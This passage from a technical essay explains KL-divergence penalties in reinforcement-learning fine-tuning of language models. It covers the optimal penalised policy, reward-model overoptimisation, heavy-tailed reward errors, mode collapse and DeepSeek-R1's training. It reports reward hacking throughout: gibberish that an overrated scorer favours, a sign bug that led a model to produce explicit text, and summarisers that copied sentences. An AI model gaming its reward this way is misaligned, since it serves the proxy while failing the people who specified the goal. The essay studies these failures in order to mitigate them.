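If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, then e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 15, e would be 0.5 without the cap, but the cap reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. This stops one unusual batch from changing the penalty much. When the measured KL is below the target, β falls.

The researchers set a KL target of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, and used a fixed β for summaries. At 10 nats, a typical 24-token continuation is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more probable under the policy than under the reference. The new model was trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, yet labellers preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

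### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised goal has an exact solution. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

where the sums run over all possible replies. Consider a candidate policy that multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β )

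Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β ln Z

Substituting this into J makes the ρ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

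Under this solution, if one reply scores β points more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The first is ordinary, with a reference probability of 0.70 and a reward of 1. The second is better, with a reference probability of 0.299 and a reward of 2. The third is gibberish that the scorer overrates, with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 10.

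At β = 1, their weights before rescaling are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.299 × e² = 2.21 and 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.03. The total is 26.14, so the gibberish has a probability of 22.03/26.14, or 84%.

| | Ordinary reply | Better reply | Gibberish | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| β = 5 | 65% | 34% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| β = 2 | 55% | 38% | 7% | 2.0 |
| β = 1 | 7% | 8% | 84% | 8.7 |
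| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

The penalty discourages gibberish but doesn't forbid it. Language models give every string some probability, however small, so the penalty is always finite and a large enough scoring error will outweigh it. If the scorer gave the gibberish 20 points instead of 10, its share at β = 2 would rise from 7% to 92%.

A high KL penalty also limits real improvement. At β = 5, the gibberish is rare, but the probability of the better reply has risen only from 30% to 34%. The formula uses only the reward and the reference probability, so a point of reward counts the same whether it was deserved or mistaken.

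Actual training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy for their review classifier by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After the usual two million training samples, their policy earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL distance from the reference, although longer training closed most of the gap. A model can stay readable because training ended before it generated the gibberish, in which case more training with the same β could make its text worse.

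### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises a probability in light of evidence by multiplying the old probability by how well the evidence fits, then rescaling. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the same form. The reference model supplies the old probabilities, called the prior, and exp(r/β) corresponds to how well the evidence fits.

The match is exact if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. Suppose the reference model gives a blunt reply a probability of 0.6 and a polite one 0.4. The blunt reply has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and the polite one is certain to be. The weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the blunt reply's probability falls to 43%, which is how often it would appear among the reference model's inoffensive replies. Halving β squares each reply's chance of being inoffensive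 in this calculation, as if two independent readers had to approve it, and the blunt reply's probability falls to 27%.

This interpretation justifies the penalty as a way to keep the language model's knowledge of how people write while updating it with information about what they want. But Bayes' rule gives a wrong answer when the evidence is false, as in the example with three replies. At β = 1, a score of 10 against 2 counts as evidence favouring the gibberish by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000.

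Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a model that never swears can start with the reference model's distribution, remove every text that contains a swear word and scale up the other probabilities. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so the language doesn't degenerate. The developer can then train a model towards that target or discard the reference model's unacceptable replies. Unlike the KL penalty, such a ban is absolute, but it works only for faults that a program can recognise.

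They go on to question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Maximising reward without a KL term had ruined models' output in several kinds of task. But generative distributional control, which minimises the forward KL divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reward maximisation, had given results comparable to the usual penalty. They conclude that the penalty's success comes from matching a distribution rather than from maximising reward, but acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on practical choices such as the size of β.

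### Fluent text with the wrong goal

Ziegler and colleagues report that a change to OpenAI's code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in the happy-continuation task. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards low ratings while keeping its text close to natural language.

The penalty most likely kept its correct sign because it was reversed twice. The first reversal would have applied to the whole combined reward R, including the penalty, and the second would have restored the penalty's sign, leaving only the reward model's score reversed.

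The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest that labellers should have had a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull.

The accident shows that keeping text readable is separate from choosing the right goal. The KL penalty kept the English fluent, which made the output worse than gibberish would have been.

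The summarisation models failed less dramatically, even though both signs were correct. Models trained only on human preferences copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% and 96% of comparisons respectively. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspect that some labellers also looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The summaries were fluent and mostly true, but the models produced them by selecting sentences, and the researchers had hoped they would learn to summarise.

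### From summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the same penalised reward but supervised the labellers more closely. They also trained the model on human-written summaries before the reward training and used that version as the new reference, so the penalty now favoured text that read like a summary. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on human examples. When the penalty was weak enough, however, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

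InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests customers sent to OpenAI's models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers preferred the largest version's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time.

But reward training with the KL penalty alone made the model worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less well-behaved models. To reduce it, they mixed in updates on the kind of text used for GPT-3's original training:

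average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

The weight γ sets how much the ordinary language training counts. Adding this term reduced the drop in performance on every test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the model outperformed GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Labellers' preference for the model's outputs hardly changed.

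Raising β alone cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results.

This is probably because the penalty applies only to replies to the customers' prompts. Making those replies more like the reference model's has little bearing on how the model will handle a reading test or a French sentence. The pretraining text is far more varied, so it can protect skills that the reward training never uses.

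The added training on pretraining text did not correct the reward model's biases. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed possible factors. The researchers suspect that it hedges partly because they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to favour hedging. Hedged answers are ordinary English, so neither the KL penalty nor the pretraining text would discourage them much.

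### Estimating the KL from samples

Two ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled replies are common. For each sampled token, let s be the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Then

K1 = −ln s

K3 = s − 1 − ln s

K1 is the per-token penalty in the formula used by Ziegler and colleagues. It is negative whenever the reference model assigns a token a higher probability than the policy does, so it varies widely from sample to sample. K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

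K1 and K3 both equal the true KL divergence on average. Suppose the policy chooses words A and B with equal probability, while the reference gives A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75. K1 is 0.693 for A and −0.405 for B, and K3 is 0.193 for A and 0.095 for B. Both average 0.144 nats, the true value.

Training, however, depends on the gradient, which is how the KL changes as the policy's weights change. A correct estimate of the KL doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient depends on where the program puts the estimate.

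If the KL estimate goes into the reward, the program treats it as a fixed deduction and makes replies with large deductions less probable. If it goes into the loss, which the program minimises directly, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the estimate for the replies it has already sampled. This leaves out the effect of the weights on which replies are sampled. In general, the correct gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two methods.

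K1 is a special case because its gradient averages exactly zero when it is used in the loss. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the effects of raising some and lowering others cancel out. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole correct gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise.

The table below shows this calculation for words A and B. A positive number means the penalty pushes A's probability back down towards the reference's 0.25. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results with real language models.

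| Estimate and position | Push when policy gives A 0.5 | Push when policy gives A 0.9 | Training of real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 1.10 | 3.30 | |
| K1 in the reward | 1.10 | 3.30 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.10 | −3.93 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 1.00 | 7.22 | Stable |

Including K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.9, it rarely outputs B, although the reference usually would. This makes K3 large for B, at 4.49. The program deducts that amount from the reward whenever the policy outputs B, so the policy learns to avoid B, even though outputting it more often would bring the policy closer to the reference.

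GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts K3 in the loss. This term gives the gradient of a forward KL divergence for each token, measured on text that the policy writes. It holds the policy near the reference, but it isn't the reverse KL penalty in the usual formula.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition maths problems with four values of β. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but with β at 0.05, K1 in the reward gave better results. Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Neither the randomness of the models' output nor how far it had moved from the reference explained the difference.

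A model may not need the penalty even when its gradient is correct. In these experiments, smaller values of β generally gave better scores, and in a separate test on predicting what computer programs do, training with no penalty worked best. These results count against a simple reading of Korbak and colleagues' claim that reward maximisation without a KL term leads to degeneration. The penalty was more useful when the model trained on replies from older versions of itself, a common way to save time, and several of those runs were unstable without it. All these tests measured whether answers were correct, so they don't show which arrangement keeps the writing most readable.

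### Correcting only the bad replies

A KL penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, including an improvement. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constraint that takes effect only when a reply has something wrong with it. The method prompts the reference model to fix the policy's reply with as few corrections as possible, then trains the policy to make the corrected version more probable. If the reply is fine, the reference model should copy it unchanged, which leaves the policy free to keep moving away from its starting point.

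They tested the idea on dialogue and programming with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward levelled off early with an ordinary KL penalty, rose and then collapsed with no constraint, and kept rising with the corrections. In a separate programming experiment with a smaller model, the method beat DAPO by an average relative margin of 31% on four tests. DAPO is a recent algorithm whose designers argue against KL penalties.

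The reference model sometimes makes a reply worse, so the program keeps a correction only if it scores higher than the original. This works well if the scorer is hard to fool, as when it checks code by running tests. But as the example with three replies shows, if the scorer gives gibberish 10 points and a sensible correction 2, the program will discard the correction and keep rewarding the gibberish.

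## How much goal achievement a given distance buys

When training penalises a policy for every nat it moves from the reference model, it matters how much real improvement each nat brings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the true score rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Later work has confirmed this broad pattern and has also found that the KL penalty can fail completely against rare, enormous scoring errors and does little to keep a model's answers varied.

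### A reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring reply always counted as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and checked the results with the gold model.

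The gold score is the true goal by definition here, so the gap between proxy and goal is easy to measure. The design leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Reward models may also resemble one another more than they resemble people, which the researchers list as a reason the results might not transfer.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence describing a tornado as a swirling cloud of air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The tornado reply is fluent English, but it scores well only on the proxy. Results for a single prompt are noisy, though. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge reply.

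### The distance of best-of-n

Best-of-n never changes the model's weights, but it does change which replies come out, so it has a KL divergence from the reference like any other policy. Let u be the share of the reference model's replies that score lower than the winner. For one random reply, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n replies, the density of u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

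KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, so each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is exact only if no two samples tie. It is an upper bound if the reference model often repeats a reply or the scorer often gives different replies the same score. For example, if a prompt has two possible replies, each with probability 0.5, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one. This puts it about 0.69 nats (ln 2) from the reference, but the formula gives 1.84. Long replies seldom repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them if the scores are fine-grained. It can be badly off for one-word answers. The formula applies to a single choice among whole replies, not to repeated choices between blocks of tokens.

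### Two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows simple curves when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and fitted two constants, a and b, separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

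| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting score at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Most of the gain comes early. On the best-of-n curve, the first 9% of the KL distance to the peak brings half of the possible gain. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 6.25 nats. Best-of-16 would achieve 79% of that gain at 1.84 nats. At 25 nats, four times the distance to the peak, the policy would be no better than before optimisation.

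The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain. It has an infinite slope at zero distance, so it can't be right for very small changes, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed another constant.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the policies' win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence that performance rises and then falls as d grows is therefore much better than the evidence for any exact formula.

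Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Some of a policy's changes, such as random changes of wording, may have nothing to do with the reward but still add to the KL. A limit of 10 nats might therefore be too loose for best-of-n and too tight for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

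### Better proxies and more data

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while *b* fell smoothly. The peak's position depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, so a small decrease in *b* moves the peak much further out. With *a* fixed at 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

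Gao and colleagues think a and b reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would still rise. This kind of noise can't explain a fall in the gold score, which they attribute mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

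A larger policy didn't make the problem worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

More comparisons helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model replies as having independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation σ, and prove that

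true gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit exists because a small budget allows only a mild preference for good replies. At 1.84 nats the limit is 1.92σ, and picking the best of 16 replies with a perfect scorer comes close, at 1.77σ. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about the rest.

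The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A budget larger than that lets the policy exploit the proxy more, with no prospect of a better result. More data also helps only slowly. If every reply is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, plain ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. That result hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic forms, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. They selected and reweighted sampled replies, and haven't yet tested the rule by training a policy or with human judges.

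### The penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they added one, at several strengths, the gold scores still fell on the same curve, so a policy 20 nats from the start had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading.

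They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The result also concerns only the gold score, so two policies with equal gold scores at the same distance could still differ in how readable or varied their text is.

In the earlier summarisation work, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers trained policies with different KL penalties, letting one policy reach a KL of 250, and human labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. The rise and fall in quality therefore isn't an artefact of using a gold model. But the experiment varied optimisation by changing the penalty, so we can't tell from it whether stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well.

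A recent experiment on maths reasoning is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its score on a competition test, AIME 2024, began to fall. They then continued training with that best version as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only postponed the fall. With β at 1, the score held steady because the model had nearly stopped learning. The reward was for correct answers, so a flawed proxy didn't cause the fall. The model kept improving on its training problems with methods that didn't work on new ones.

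### Rare replies with enormous scores

A small KL divergence sounds like a guarantee that the policy behaves much like the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it doesn't guarantee a sensible average reward. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare in the reference model's replies. An error X is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive number t,

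e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, meaning its extremes become rare at least exponentially fast, such a policy's true value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's.

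The policy copies the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally gives a reply whose reward is far higher than it deserves. In the table below, the chance that a reply from the reference model gets a reward above x is 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case. Each policy raises the average reward by about 10 points or more.

| Overrated replies score above | The policy gives one | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
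|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in 100 replies | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | once in 100,000 replies | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence from the reference shrinks towards zero as the overrated replies become more extreme. The policy in the second row matches the reference in 99,999 replies out of 100,000, so its users would notice no improvement. With a light tail, extreme replies are so improbable under the reference that the KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

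The result is more encouraging when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Lowering β then makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model as well. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one reached 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary replies, but it was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain about 0.02 points on average.

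The disaster is provably possible, but it did not appear in these tests. A search can't cover every string, and future reward models may behave differently. However, the proof shows only that bad policies exist, and training might never reach one. A reward with an upper limit, such as one point for a correct answer, prevents the problem. But a limit can distort the goal if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares.

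These findings don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, since reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy matches it for very good and very bad replies. For mediocre replies, with true quality between −1 and 1, the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre replies with large positive errors, so strong enough selection brings average quality back to its starting level.

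### Why the replies become alike

Loss of variety is a separate problem, which can arise even when every reward is correct. Researchers often blame reverse KL's tolerance for dropped replies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the size of β and the scale of the rewards matter more. The best policy under a reverse KL penalty weights each reply by its reference probability ρ(y) and by exp(r(y)/β), so for any two replies

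ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the reward difference divided by β is 100, so the best policy makes the higher-reward reply e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times more probable than the other.

If two replies have the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, the second term is zero. A solution that was 50 times rarer than another under the reference stays 50 times rarer whatever the value of β, so lowering the penalty to encourage exploration doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this is also true of a forward KL penalty.

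Their remedy, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), changes the rewards so that every good reply becomes equally likely. The developer sets a threshold for "good", and the program picks an anchor z, such as the most probable good reply. Each good reply y then gets the reward

r(z) + β ln( ρ(z) / ρ(y) )

Rarer replies get a larger bonus, which exactly cancels their lower reference probability. Replies below the threshold keep their original rewards.

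GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

On open-ended creative questions, the gains were less clear. The original Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 4.01 distinct answers per question, compared with 3.96 after training with GRPO. MARA averaged 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored better on a reward model not used in training. But it did no better than GRPO on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, and all the trained models scored below the original on that measure.

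MARA also needs the right threshold. In the earlier example of an ordinary reply, a better one and overrated gibberish, a KL penalty with β = 5 limited the gibberish's probability to 0.6%. With a threshold of 2 points, MARA counts both the better reply and the gibberish as good and makes them equally likely, at about 26% each. The method is much safer with a program that checks answers than with a reward model that can give nonsense a high score.

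### Collapse during training

The formula for the best policy doesn't fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. It predicts that the two answers should keep their original ratio, but most runs dropped one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation based on how the policy changes during training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked answers.) In a simplified model with no KL term, the correct solution that starts out most probable eventually gets all the probability, even though all correct solutions earn the same reward.

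This happens because training reinforces only what the model samples. If the model gives one correct solution twice as often as another, the first gets about twice as much reinforcement, which makes it more common still. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards that of the reference model, but if β is very small, the penalty may be too weak to matter.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL term only counteracting it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability under the policy. An outcome's reward then shrinks as it becomes more common, and training converges to a policy where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. The KL term is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, only to keep the policy close to the reference.

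A model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. If the reward is 1 for valid text and 0 for anything else, the ideal policy is the reference model with all invalid text removed, as in the earlier example of a ban on swearing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't match that distribution exactly. Among the policies the network can represent, those that most reliably produce valid text tend to repeat a few safe outputs, and a small β pushes training towards them. The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction.

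### Other ways to limit distance

Several recent methods replace the reverse KL penalty or add to it. Forward KL is the obvious candidate and worked well in *The Choice of Divergence*, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is different from minimising the forward KL to an ideal policy. Minimising that divergence would make the policy cover every good reply, but it requires samples from the ideal policy, which are unavailable. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this minimisation within small groups of replies. The policy writes several replies to a prompt, the program uses their rewards to work out how probable each should be relative to the others, and training moves the policy towards those proportions. The method still does nothing to make a good reply more likely if the policy never samples it.

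Huang and colleagues found that raising β, the weight on the usual penalty, cut the reverse KL sharply but reduced the forward KL much more slowly, so the policy was still losing solutions that the reference model would have used. Their method drops the penalty and adds one correct solution from the reference model to each group of training samples. This keeps the policy training on methods it might otherwise lose, and its score on AIME 2024 stopped falling.

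*SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to preserve variety by removing the KL term, changing the divergence or reducing β during training. These changes can help a model find a correct answer within several attempts, but they often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

A chi-squared penalty is stricter about large departures from the reference. It uses

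χ²(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y) − 1

which depends on the probability ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm. As long as no probability comes out negative, the best policy under this penalty is

π*(y) = ρ(y) × ( 1 + (r(y) − average reward under ρ) / (2β) )

A reply's probability now rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, which makes a large difference in the example with three replies.

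| Penalty | Ordinary reply | Better reply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 2 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.3 | 34% | 64% | 1.5% |

Under the KL penalty, the better reply is at most 39% likely at any β, because lowering β further shifts probability to the gibberish. Raising the gibberish's score from 10 points to 20 increased its probability to 92% under that KL penalty, but would increase it only from 0.5% to 1% in the second row.

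A limit on χ² also rules out the exploit that Kwa and colleagues found, if the reward has finite variance under the reference model. This is because the gain in average reward cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of χ². In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gives an overrated reply once in 100,000 has a KL of 0.0003 nats but a χ² of about 100 million.

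The same strictness makes the χ² penalty hard to use on long texts. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy with a KL of 10 nats from the reference, the target Ziegler and colleagues used for happy story continuations, has a χ² of at least 22,000. A few samples with enormous probability ratios can account for most of that total, so χ² is hard to estimate from the limited number of replies that can be generated during training.

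## Reasoning models trained with little or no KL penalty

Since at least 2024, developers have trained models to reason in writing by rewarding them for correct answers to maths and programming problems. A program can check these answers, so there is no learned reward model with errors the policy could exploit, and many developers have cut the KL penalty to almost nothing or removed it. But the reward does not depend on what the model writes before its answer, and that reasoning can become hard to read. This matters to users who want to follow a solution, and to safety researchers who read the reasoning for signs of what a model is about to do.

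### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it from a model that had only learned to predict text, using equally weighted rewards for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

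The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the original model. As its work improved, it also re-examined its own steps more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more frequent.

The training did include a KL penalty, but a very weak one. For each problem, the GRPO algorithm samples a group of 16 replies and gives each an advantage:

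A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 replies are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. At the start of an update, the push on each token's log-probability is proportional to

A − β(1 − s)

where s is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. When the policy overuses a token, s is below 1, so the penalty can't push the token down by more than β. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the push from a correct reply at least 1,700 times larger. A small, steady penalty may still limit random drift in words that have no bearing on the answer, but it can do little about a habit that accompanies correct answers.

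The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but not how far it moves overall. If a rare word's probability grew by a factor of 1.5 in each of the 26 periods, it would end up about 38,000 times its starting value, yet it would never exceed 1.5 times its value under the current reference.

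DeepSeek's researchers expected a model to change a lot over thousands of steps, and they wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable. They also wanted long replies, but the KL penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT adds up over the tokens of a reply. At 0.01 nats per token and a β of 0.01, the penalty on a 10,000-token reply is a full point, equal to the reward for a correct answer, while the penalty on a 1,000-token reply is a tenth of a point. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens, so it doesn't discourage length in this way.

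### What the language-consistency reward repaired

To make a more readable model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first collected correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers trained the original model on these examples, then began reward training with an extra term:

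language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The total reward is the accuracy reward plus a language reward, which is the fraction of the reply's words that are in the right language. A correct reply with a fifth of its words in the wrong language therefore scores 0.2 less than an equally correct one entirely in the right language. This difference matters most when every reply in a group is correct, because then only the language reward separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even small differences.

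In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, training without the language reward led to more and more language mixing. Adding the reward kept language consistency steady, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. *DeepSeek-R1* uses the reward anyway because people prefer readable output. The reward discourages only language mixing, so a string of repeated English words would still receive the maximum language reward.

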